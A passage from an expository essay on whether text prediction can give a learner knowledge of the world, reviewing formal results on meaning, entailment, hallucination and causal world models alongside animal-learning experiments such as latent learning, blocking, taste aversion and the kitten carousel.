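How much text reveals about the world is partly a mathematical question. Studies of blind people can help show whether understanding words for sights requires seeing. Measuring the value of acting, as opposed to watching, requires comparisons between learners that differ in little else, which thought experiments about octopuses and robots don't provide.

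No amount of such evidence would settle some other disagreements. Two people could agree on everything inside a model and still disagree about whether its history matters to what its states are about, as they would with the network that got its parameters by luck. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose auditing a system on several criteria rather than treating grounding as a yes-or-no matter. One criterion is whether the relevant mechanisms lie inside the system and, for strong claims, whether it acquired them by learning or evolution. Another is whether its meanings match the intended ones. Such an audit lets researchers report a system's history separately from what it can do now. The lucky network would meet the criterion on meanings but fail the one on history, because it did not acquire its mechanisms by learning or evolution.

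## Mathematical results on text, truth and action

### A lake that seldom freezes

The best predictor of text can differ from the best predictor of events. Suppose 100 writers mention a lake and 80 of them say that it freezes in December, but it froze in only 20 of the past 100 Decembers. The best text predictor would then give "freezes" a probability of 0.8, while the best event predictor would give freezing a probability of 0.2.

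Suppose we use both numbers to forecast the ice. The average loss per December is

for 0.8: −(0.2 log 0.8 + 0.8 log 0.2) = 1.33

for 0.2: −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8) = 0.50

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every year would have a loss of 0.69, so as a forecast of ice the text predictor's number is worse than a coin toss. If we score the same two numbers on the writers' sentences, the losses swap places.

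The training text could also include an equal number of passages that quote the local weather log. Each would open with something like "Weather log, December 1931", and 20 out of 100 would go on to say that the lake froze. A model that gave the same answer after both kinds of opening would do best to answer 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that distinguished them could reduce its loss to 0.50 by answering 0.8 after a writer's opening and 0.2 after the log's. Text prediction would therefore push the model to encode the true frequency, which a user could get by asking for a line of the log. Sutton's claim that a language model can predict what people would say but not what will happen is too strong for a case like this.

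Still, nothing in the loss identifies 0.2 as the fact. Exactly the same passages could come from a world in which the writers are right, the lake froze in 80 Decembers, and the log-keeper was careless. Training on them would produce the same model. Real text contains more clues, such as ferry timetables and reports of skating accidents, and a careless log would fit badly with them. To save capacity, a model might then use a single representation of the ice for all these texts. Whether real models do so is a question for experiments on truth inside models. The theorems below mostly concern what a learner could work out in principle.

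### What assertions reveal about meaning

Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns a programming language from raw code without seeing any program run, and they doubted that it could learn what the programs compute. One objection is that programmers put tests in their code. After setting x to 3, a programmer may add a line asserting that x equals 3, which stops the program if x has any other value. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so the code contains evidence about which expressions have the same value.

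In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) investigated whether this evidence is enough. They gave the learner more evidence than any real text would, in the form of an "assertion oracle" that correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must use a finite number of queries to turn each expression into a representation. It succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if another program without access to the oracle can always determine from two of these representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

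The learner can succeed whenever an expression has the same value everywhere it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Their proof is a short procedure:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Go down the list and query the oracle about whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first match and use its position in the list as the representation.

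In a language of sums, the procedure gives the position of "4" for both "2+2" and "3+1", and the position of "5" for "2+3". It always stops, because the expression itself is on the list.

The learner may fail when an expression's value can change with its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program tests whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to represent when this test is true. Suppose it queries the oracle about n = 10, 500 and 9,000, and the test is true each time. The answers would be the same whether M were infinite or 9,001, so the learner forms the same representation in both cases. For n = 9,001, that representation must be wrong in one of them. If the learner makes more queries, the same problem arises at a larger number. A version in English replaces the test with the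 sentences "There is a number" and "n is less than it".

This impossibility result is valid, but it depends on requiring the learner to be perfect over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for numbers up to a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes, so a learner that was right about every program anyone will ever run could still count as failing. They expect natural language to be harder than code, since the value of an English expression often depends on the state of the world and not just on nearby words. They do not prove that their result extends to natural language.

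*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review, describes this work as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument. The description fits the counterexample better than the theorem about transparent languages. In that theorem, the learner works out which expressions share a value without ever observing one. It learns a relation between meanings from indirect evidence, which Bender and Koller's principle seemed to rule out. But the learner represents "2+2" only as a position in a list of strings. Whether that position means four is the question about structure and reference that divided the philosophers.

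### Entailment from an ideal text predictor

Few English sentences explicitly assert that two things are equal, but people's choices about what to say next also carry information about meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use those choices to recover entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true.

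The analysis starts with a "uniformly truthful" speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences he or she believes. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". A made-up language with two sentences shows why. Half the speakers believe that John has exactly one cat, so they can only say "John has a cat". The other half believe he has two, so they say "John has a cat" or "John has at least two cats" with equal probability.

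Anyone who says "John has at least two cats" belongs to the second group, so their next sentence is equally likely to be the same one or "John has a cat". Because these probabilities are equal, the test correctly shows that having at least two cats entails having a cat. After "John has a cat", the next sentence is the same one with probability 5/6 and "John has at least two cats" with probability 1/6. These probabilities differ, so the test correctly shows that having a cat doesn't entail having at least two. A learner could get both results by counting sentences, without knowing what "cat" means.

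People don't choose true sentences at random, of course. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a more general result for what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers want to inform a listener but also want to be brief. In a situation w, the probability of a text z is proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is the information the text gives the listener about w, c is the cost of producing it, and α sets how much information counts against cost. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

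p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

If x entails y, saying y after x gives the listener no new information and only takes effort. The same is true of saying y after y. The two ratios are therefore equal if and only if x entails y.

The theorem assumes a predictor that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that plain counting would need about 10 billion sentences for the test to work on four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of the data that trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would need about 10 million times as much data. A trained model could generalise instead of counting, but the test depends on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do that, so a model can estimate this probability badly without much effect on its average loss. In a small simulation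 with seven possible utterances, a simple statistical model separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, later tried a similar test on real language models and natural sentences. The test picked out entailments well above chance on many datasets, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. They traced the reversal to people repeating and restating themselves more than the theory's idealised speakers do. The result weakens that theory of speakers but strengthens the broader claim that models learn something about entailment from how people put sentences together.

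None of this requires the sentences to be true. As Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen note, a truthful speaker in their sense only has to believe what he or she says. People who wrongly believe that the lake froze on 12 December also believe that it froze in December, so a predictor can learn the entailment just as well from their text as from accurate text. An ideal predictor can thus learn which claims follow from which while having no way to tell which are true. Knowing these entailments still helps a learner find out what is true, because it can notice when a log contradicts a ferry timetable.

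### Why calibrated text predictors produce falsehoods

In the lake example, a text predictor is wrong because most of the writers are wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that even if the training text contains no errors, a good predictor of that text will produce falsehoods when used to generate text. One can estimate the rate of these falsehoods from the training data.

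Kalai and Vempala's result is about calibrated predictors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In their version for pieces of information, a language model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it produces with probability z also occur, on average, with probability z in the source of its training text.

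The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training text consists of ten sentences, each giving someone's birthday. Three are about Ana, three about Ben, two about Cal, one about Dee and one about Eve, so two of the ten state a fact that appears exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 0.2, to estimate the chance that the next sentence from the same source will state a fact the learner hasn't seen. A calibrated model should therefore put about 0.2 of its probability on unseen birthdays. But it has no way to pick the right date for a new person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 0.2 goes to false statements.

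The model may get Dee's and Eve's birthdays right. They matter to the argument because facts that appear once indicate how many others never appeared. With probability of at least 99 per cent, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

rate of falsehoods ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, F is the number of arbitrary facts, and H is the number of similar statements that are false.

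Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". If there are N training examples, a share s of them are questions that received an answer exactly once, and each question has at least E wrong answers, then with the same confidence

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above 1/E to its own answers and to the training answers. With only ten examples, the formula gives no useful bound, because the amounts subtracted would exceed one. With 100 million examples about birthdays, s = 0.2, E = 364 and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1 per cent,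 so the lower bound can't be raised much.

Standard training pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too much or too little probability to its more confident answers as a group, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling would lower the cross-entropy loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such change can lower it further, so δ is zero. In practice, base models are often well calibrated. The base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training made it less so.

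The bound depends on the strong assumptions that false alternatives greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala can partly relax the second assumption, but as *Innovation* (2026) points out, one version of their bound becomes uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. The argument also doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that recur often in the text. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, so invented references must have another cause, perhaps the models' limited capacity.

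Some kinds of model can avoid falsehoods. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would be a poor predictor of text. Post-training can move a model towards saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, if the scoring favours this. Under ordinary exam marking, with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and the same guess loses almost nine points on average.

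This result is less relevant to the difference between text and events than it may seem. An event predictor with no information about a stranger's birthday would also have to give each date a probability of 1/365, and that would not be a false belief. The language model is equally ignorant, and the falsehood arises when it generates text by picking one date and stating it. The model need not be treating that date as factual, since it may have given the other dates the same probability.

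### Why watching does not settle what acting will do

Recording events accurately doesn't by itself tell a learner what would happen if it intervened. Take 200 invented patients, half of them severely ill.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 4 |
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 68 |

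The drug raises recovery from 20 to 40 per cent among severely ill patients and from 80 to 90 per cent among mildly ill ones. But doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill, so 50 per cent of those who took it recovered, against 68 per cent of the others. An observer who records only the drug and the outcome will predict these overall rates correctly, but would be wrong to conclude from them that the drug does harm. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

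Researchers write P(recovery | drug) for the share of recoveries among those who happened to take the drug, and P(recovery | do(drug)) for the share if someone gave it to everyone regardless of their condition. With equal numbers of severe and mild patients, these are

P(recovery | drug) = 0.50

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

If nobody received the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. Giving the drug therefore raises a patient's chance of recovery, even though observing that a patient received it is evidence that the patient is less likely to recover.

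Recording severity solves the problem only if the observer knows that severity came before the drug. The table could contain exactly the same numbers if a coin toss had decided who took the drug, severity had been assessed a week later, and the drug itself had made many patients worse. In that case, 50 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 68 per cent if no one did, so the drug would do harm. Adding more rows to the same table would never distinguish the two cases. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations almost always leave some questions about interventions unanswered.

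Text predictors are passive learners, but they can get past this limit because many writers have carried out experiments. The report of a randomised trial describes what happened when someone intervened, and a model that learns to predict such reports can learn 0.65 and 0.50 as readily as any other numbers. This may give a text predictor an advantage over a system that only watches clinics. The advantage depends on somebody having run the trial and described it correctly, and the loss is computed the same way for the trial report as for a newspaper column about a miracle cure.

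### What successful agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned what causes what in that environment.

The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing one variable or shifting its value, and the agent knows what has changed but gets no further training. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions alone are enough to work out the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff, and the probabilities of those variables. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions give an approximate model,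 which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, good decisions can be worked out from an accurate causal model.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision flips. In a simplified version using the lake, an agent bets on whether the lake will freeze and wins if it is right. The natural chance of ice is 0.2, so it bets against ice. Suppose the agent is then told that a machine will freeze the lake with probability q, and that otherwise nature will take its course. The chance of ice becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only that the bets flip at 0.375 can calculate that the natural chance is 0.2. If closing a dam upstream moves the flip to q = 1/6, the natural chance of ice with the dam closed must be 0.4. The observer can therefore infer from the bets that closing the dam causes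 the chance of ice to rise.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well after interventions on every relevant variable, and no real agent has been tested on anything close to that range. Its decision also must not affect the variables that determine its payoff, so an agent that bets on the ice must not be able to melt it. The result therefore applies better to diagnosis and forecasting than to robots. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this second restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect those variables.

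Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do change their surroundings. Here the environment stays the same but the goals vary. Goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far its chance of reaching any goal, up to that depth, can fall below the best possible chance, as a proportion. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices, one can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

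√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.19 for goals of 11 steps, 0.06 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle long sequences must therefore have learned fairly precise probabilities, even if it fails quite often.

The method again uses choices between two options. For example, one could have an agent attempt an action a hundred times and let it choose between two goals, that the action works at most k times or that it works more than k times. One can then estimate roughly how often the action works from the value of k at which a competent agent switches goals. The method does not work for agents that need only achieve an immediate result. They can choose the best action without knowing how likely it is to succeed, and Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such agents put no useful limits on the probabilities.

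Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and in which every state is reachable from every other. It therefore does not cover a person trying to keep a job or a robot in a busy kitchen, who see only part of the relevant state.

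Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If two features of an environment always change together, an agent can plan with their joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone interferes with one of them. The 2025 result guarantees a model of how actions change the state, which is close to the kind of "world model" Sutton wanted, while the 2024 result also guarantees a causal model of the variables.

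Neither theorem assumes anything about how the agent was trained, which is their most important feature for the dispute over text. If an agent built on a language model reliably reached many long goals in some environment, its choices would have to encode that environment's transition probabilities, just as a robot's would. So the theorems don't support the claim that text can't produce a world model. They also don't show that it can, since an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and may never become competent enough for the theorems to apply.

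"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would contain a world model in this sense.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Confounding causes a further problem when engineers turn a text predictor into an agent. The simplest way to do this is to train it on records of skilled people at work, let it predict what such a person would do next, and carry out that prediction. The agent may then mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

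For example, imagine records of 100 December trips to the lake by local guides, who tested the ice but didn't write down the result. The ice was thick on 20 trips, and the guides walked across on 18 of them. It was thin on the other 80, and they walked across on 4 and went round the shore on the rest. A traveller who reads that a guide walked across can infer that the ice was thick with a probability of 18/22, or about 0.82.

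Suppose a model trained on these records leads a trip without testing the ice. It predicts "walk across" with probability 0.22, as in the records, and a random draw selects that action. If the model then treats this choice as it would treat a guide's, it raises the probability of thick ice from 0.2 to 0.82. The increase is unjustified because the draw neither depended on the ice nor changed it. In the notation used for the drug, P(thick | walk) is 0.82, while P(thick | do(walk)) is still 0.2.

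The error also distorts what the model learns afterwards. Suppose the ice cracks loudly, which happens half the time on thin ice and one time in 20 on thick ice. The probability of thick ice should fall from 0.2 to about 0.02. Because the model starts from 0.82, its probability falls only to 0.31, so it remains far too confident that the ice is thick.

A similar error could occur in ordinary text. In an accurate obituary, a precise date of birth is a sign that the writer looked it up. After making up a date, a base model might continue as though the date had been looked up, adding details that fit a well-researched article. This would explain how one false statement leads to others, although the model's probabilities before it generated the date would have shown its uncertainty.

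Ortega and colleagues propose treating an action as an intervention once the agent has produced it. The agent should then learn about its task only from what the action leads to, such as the cracking ice, and not from the fact that it acted. This requires knowing which parts of the record are the agent's own actions and how they relate causally to the rest. They recommend training the agent's predictions of observations on what actually followed, and its actions on what an expert would have done in its position. Such training uses information about the agent's own situation that a fixed collection of other people's records lacks.

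Delusions of this kind need a hidden common cause, in this case the thickness, which the guides knew but which was missing from the records. If the guides had written down everything that influenced their decisions, a model that read the same notes could treat its own choices as it treated theirs without error. Ortega and colleagues accept that the problem may be minor in many practical domains. Its effect on a given model depends on how much the people being imitated knew but did not write down.

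## Experiments on how animals learn about the world

In the lake example, a model copies the records of guides who tested the ice. Animals mostly have to test things for themselves. In a laboratory, researchers can control what an animal senses, what it does and what happens to it afterwards, so they can find out how much its knowledge depends on rewards, its own movement, what it inherited and watching others.

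### A maze learned without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik sent hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. Another group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food until the end of their run on day 11, and up to then made about as many errors as the rats that never found any. On day 12, according to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

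Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats could learn from one meal that there was food at the end of the maze, but not the way through its 14 junctions. They must have learned most of the route during the ten days when the maze held no food. An experimenter who stopped on day 10 would have concluded that they had learned very little.

This result is easy to overstate. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that errors about latent learning persisted. The experiment doesn't prove that the rats learned without any reward, since getting out of the maze may have been mildly rewarding. It also doesn't prove that they had a map like a floor plan, since a memory of which turn leads to which junction would have been enough. But such a memory is a set of rules about what follows each action, which is what Sutton meant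 by a world model, and the rats formed it before they had much use for it.

### Learning from surprise

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found that an animal can experience two events together many times and learn almost nothing about the connection. His rats pressed a lever for food, and a rat that expects a shock stops pressing. Kamin first sounded a noise before each of 16 shocks. He then turned on a light along with the noise before each of eight more. When he later turned on the light alone, the rats kept pressing almost as usual. Rats that had received only the eight trials with both light and noise nearly stopped.

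Both groups had seen the light come before a shock equally often, so the number of pairings can't explain the difference. The first group already expected the shock because of the noise, and the light added nothing to that expectation. Psychologists call this blocking. If Kamin made the shock stronger when he introduced the light, the rats did learn about the light.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972:

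ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

V is how strongly a cue predicts the outcome, ΔV is the change in V after one trial, and V_total is the sum of V over all the cues present. The parameter λ is the largest value that the outcome can support, and is zero if the outcome doesn't happen. The parameter α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. Suppose λ = 1, αβ = 0.3, and the noise starts with V = 0.

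| Trial | Prediction error | Change in V | V after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147 | 0.657 |

The rat learns less each time because the shock surprises it less. If an equally noticeable light joins the noise on trial 4, the error is 0.343 and the light gains only about 0.10, compared with 0.30 if the noise were also new. After 16 trials with the noise alone, the light would gain only about 0.001, an effect called blocking. If the noise instead comes without the shock on trial 4, the error is −0.657 and V falls to 0.46.

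Brains contain a signal that behaves much like this error. Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons that release dopamine in monkeys' brains while the monkeys received juice. These dopamine neurons fired when the juice was unexpected. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead, and they fired less than normal if the juice didn't arrive. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning. They used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just when an expected reward arrived, at the stage where blocking would normally occur. The rats then learned more about the added cue, as if the reward had surprised them.

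Each update under the Rescorla–Wagner rule reduces the squared error between outcome and prediction. A language model's training likewise makes larger corrections after larger errors. So learning from prediction errors does not by itself distinguish animals from text predictors, though their errors are about different things. The rule also leaves out much of what animals learn. It tracks how strongly cues predict one outcome, such as a shock, so it cannot describe what Tolman and Honzik's rats learned in a maze without food.

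### What a rat is ready to learn

In the 1950s John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation and noticed that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass. He suspected that the taste of the water was the reason, which eventually led to a 1966 experiment with Robert Koelling. When a rat licked a spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill with lithium or radiation and shocked the feet of others. When they later tested each cue separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

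Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues. Shock again made the rats avoid a size but not a taste, and illness did the reverse.

The reversal is hard to reconcile with the equation above, where α depends only on the cue. Taste would need a higher α than light for animals to learn more about it when the outcome is illness, but a lower α for them to learn less about it when the outcome is shock. The strength of learning must therefore depend on the particular pairing of cue and outcome.

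However, the 1966 study had no control groups, a serious flaw that Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make rats wary of new tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if the rats had not learned to connect these events. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but fade within hours. They then gave each rat a single pairing of light or saccharin with illness or shock. The next day they shocked the rats that had been ill and made the others ill, so that all these rats had experienced both. On day 6 the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. The other two pairings had no detectable effect.

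Adult rats might have learned from months of meals that tastes go with stomach trouble. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears had not opened. They put saccharin in the pups' mouths or placed them on smooth cardboard, then made them ill or shocked them. Pups that were made ill avoided only the taste, and pups that were shocked avoided only the cardboard. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation, though experience in the womb remains possible. Part of the ability develops after birth, since adults can connect a taste with illness that follows hours later, but the pups learned only if the injection that made them ill came immediately after the taste. The evidence is thinner than the experiment's fame suggests, because Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that used the full design with both cues and both outcomes.

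In Garcia and Koelling's experiment the taste, the light and the noise always came together, so the rats could not tell from experience which of them had caused the illness, just as the table of drug patients could not show whether the drug worked. The rats seem to have relied on an inherited expectation that illness comes from food. In nature that expectation would usually be right, since food can make animals ill and flashes of light do not. This complicates any comparison between animals and language models. If a rat learns something from one event that a model needs thousands of sentences to learn, the reason may be what the rat inherited rather than an advantage of events over text.

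### Moving and being moved

Tolman and Honzik's rats walked through the maze themselves, so we can't tell from their success whether they would have learned as much if someone had carried them. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effects of seeing from those of moving. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements pulled along a small basket carrying the other. Both saw much the same changing scene, but only the walking kitten caused the changes.

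The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. After two days of running around in a lit room, they behaved normally.

Riding might have made the kittens reluctant to move in response to anything they saw. In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested this by letting each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Later the kitten could judge the cliff with the eye it had used while walking but not with the other, which a general reluctance wouldn't explain. Held found a similar effect in people who looked through prisms that shifted their view sideways. They learned to correct their aim if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter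 moved it.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted to prisms equally well when someone else moved their hand, and some found adaptation without any movement. People can feel where their hand is while seeing it somewhere else, and this mismatch is the same whoever moves the hand. The kitten study was especially hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens could later judge depth, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to attend to could not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the riding kittens in the 1963 study had probably failed because they paid less attention.

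So there is no good case that an animal must walk to learn to see depth. The kittens that watched the toy cars were still more active than a video predictor, because they could turn their heads and choose where to look. Held's results better support a narrower claim, that moving is part of how an animal learns to match its movements to what it sees. Because stepping off a ledge is itself a movement, a kitten that fails the test may see the drop but not yet know how to respond to it.

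### Chicks and neural networks with the same view

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University controls an animal's visual experience more completely. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks form an attachment to what they see early in life and stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed the familiar object on one side and a new one on the other, from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of which the chick had never seen. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

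The chicks recognised their object from all 12 views. They did well even when the other object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in the first week than the new view of their own object was. They must have learned something more general than the images they saw.

The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated animal around it, and recorded 10,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the chicks grew up. They trained neural networks on these images without labels. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. Those that used the order of the images succeeded and failed at many of the same viewpoints as the chicks.

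In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) had earlier trained transformers, the design behind most language models, on 80,000 images per condition. At ten images a second, that is just over two hours of simulated looking. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about the layout of images than the networks usually used for vision. Training made the network produce more similar summaries for images less than about a third of a second apart, which works because views close together in time usually show the same thing. In the main test the transformers did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest one did worse than the larger ones.

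These results undermine the idea that recognition from a single object must depend on detailed inborn knowledge of objects. But the comparison between the chicks and the networks isn't quite equal. To get an answer from each network, the researchers added a simple classifier, trained it on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks received no labels and had seen only one object from one viewpoint range. The transformers also went through their images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. The experiment does show that the stream of images contained enough information for a fairly general learning method to make the objects easy to tell apart.

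The networks learned passively, since nothing they learned changed where the simulated animal went. Images from something that moved were apparently enough for this ability. The kind of image mattered for the chicks too. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, researchers raised chicks with a virtual object that was either a line drawing or had surfaces. The chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

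### Do animals imitate?

None of these animals had a teacher, and Sutton thinks this is true of animal learning in general. In the interview with Patel, he said that psychologists recognise basic processes of prediction and of trial and error, but "no basic animal learning process called imitation". He added that supervised learning, in which the learner is given examples of the desired behaviour, does not happen in nature. When Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people in the Arctic could learn to hunt seals only by copying their elders, Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small addition to the basic processes.

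To sing normally, a white-crowned sparrow needs to hear both adult song and its own attempts. A young sparrow memorises the song of adult males and months later begins to practise, gradually matching its sounds to the remembered song. Sparrows that grow up without hearing adult song sing abnormally. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that sparrows also sing abnormally if they lose their hearing after memorising the song but before practising it.

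This is learning from an example of the desired behaviour, and it is common among songbirds. Sutton can partly defend his view, though, with a point he made when he and Patel discussed babies copying their mothers' sounds, which was that nobody shows the baby which movements to make. The sparrow also hears a target sound but has to find the muscle commands through practice. A language model in text training gets more help, because the target is the token it should have produced.

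Other animals copy actions more directly. Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall (1996) let Japanese quail watch another quail get food by pressing a plate with either its beak or its foot. The watchers tended to use the same body part as the bird they had seen. Both methods moved the same plate, so the watchers must have learned more than that the plate was important. In a later experiment, quail copied the action only if they had seen the other bird get food, so they had also learned about its consequences.

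Much social learning involves no imitation. A rat that smells a particular food on another rat's breath later prefers that food. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which other monkeys seemed frightened of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The watchers became afraid of toy snakes but not of flowers. They learned about a danger from another animal's reaction to it, without any bad experience of their own. Like Garcia's rats, they learned some connections much more readily than others.

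"Never" is therefore wrong, and Sutton's more modest claim, that prediction and trial and error are more widespread and more basic, fits the evidence better. But a kind of testimony existed before language, and animals use it where trial and error would be dangerous. The monkeys, for example, could fear a snake they had never seen bite anyone.

### From brain circuits to language

In their review *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that what animals learn by acting is the foundation for human language. They discuss five groups of brain circuits that support full world models, which include the effects of actions.

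Place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in a neighbouring region work together in navigation. Each grid cell is active at many spots arranged in a hexagonal pattern. A rat's hippocampus sometimes runs through places ahead while the rat moves, and through routes elsewhere while it rests. The same system also responds in tasks unrelated to place. When rats held down a lever until a rising tone reached the right pitch, some of these cells were active at particular pitches. When people reasoned about the competence and popularity of fictional characters, their brain signals showed a sixfold symmetry like that of grid cells.

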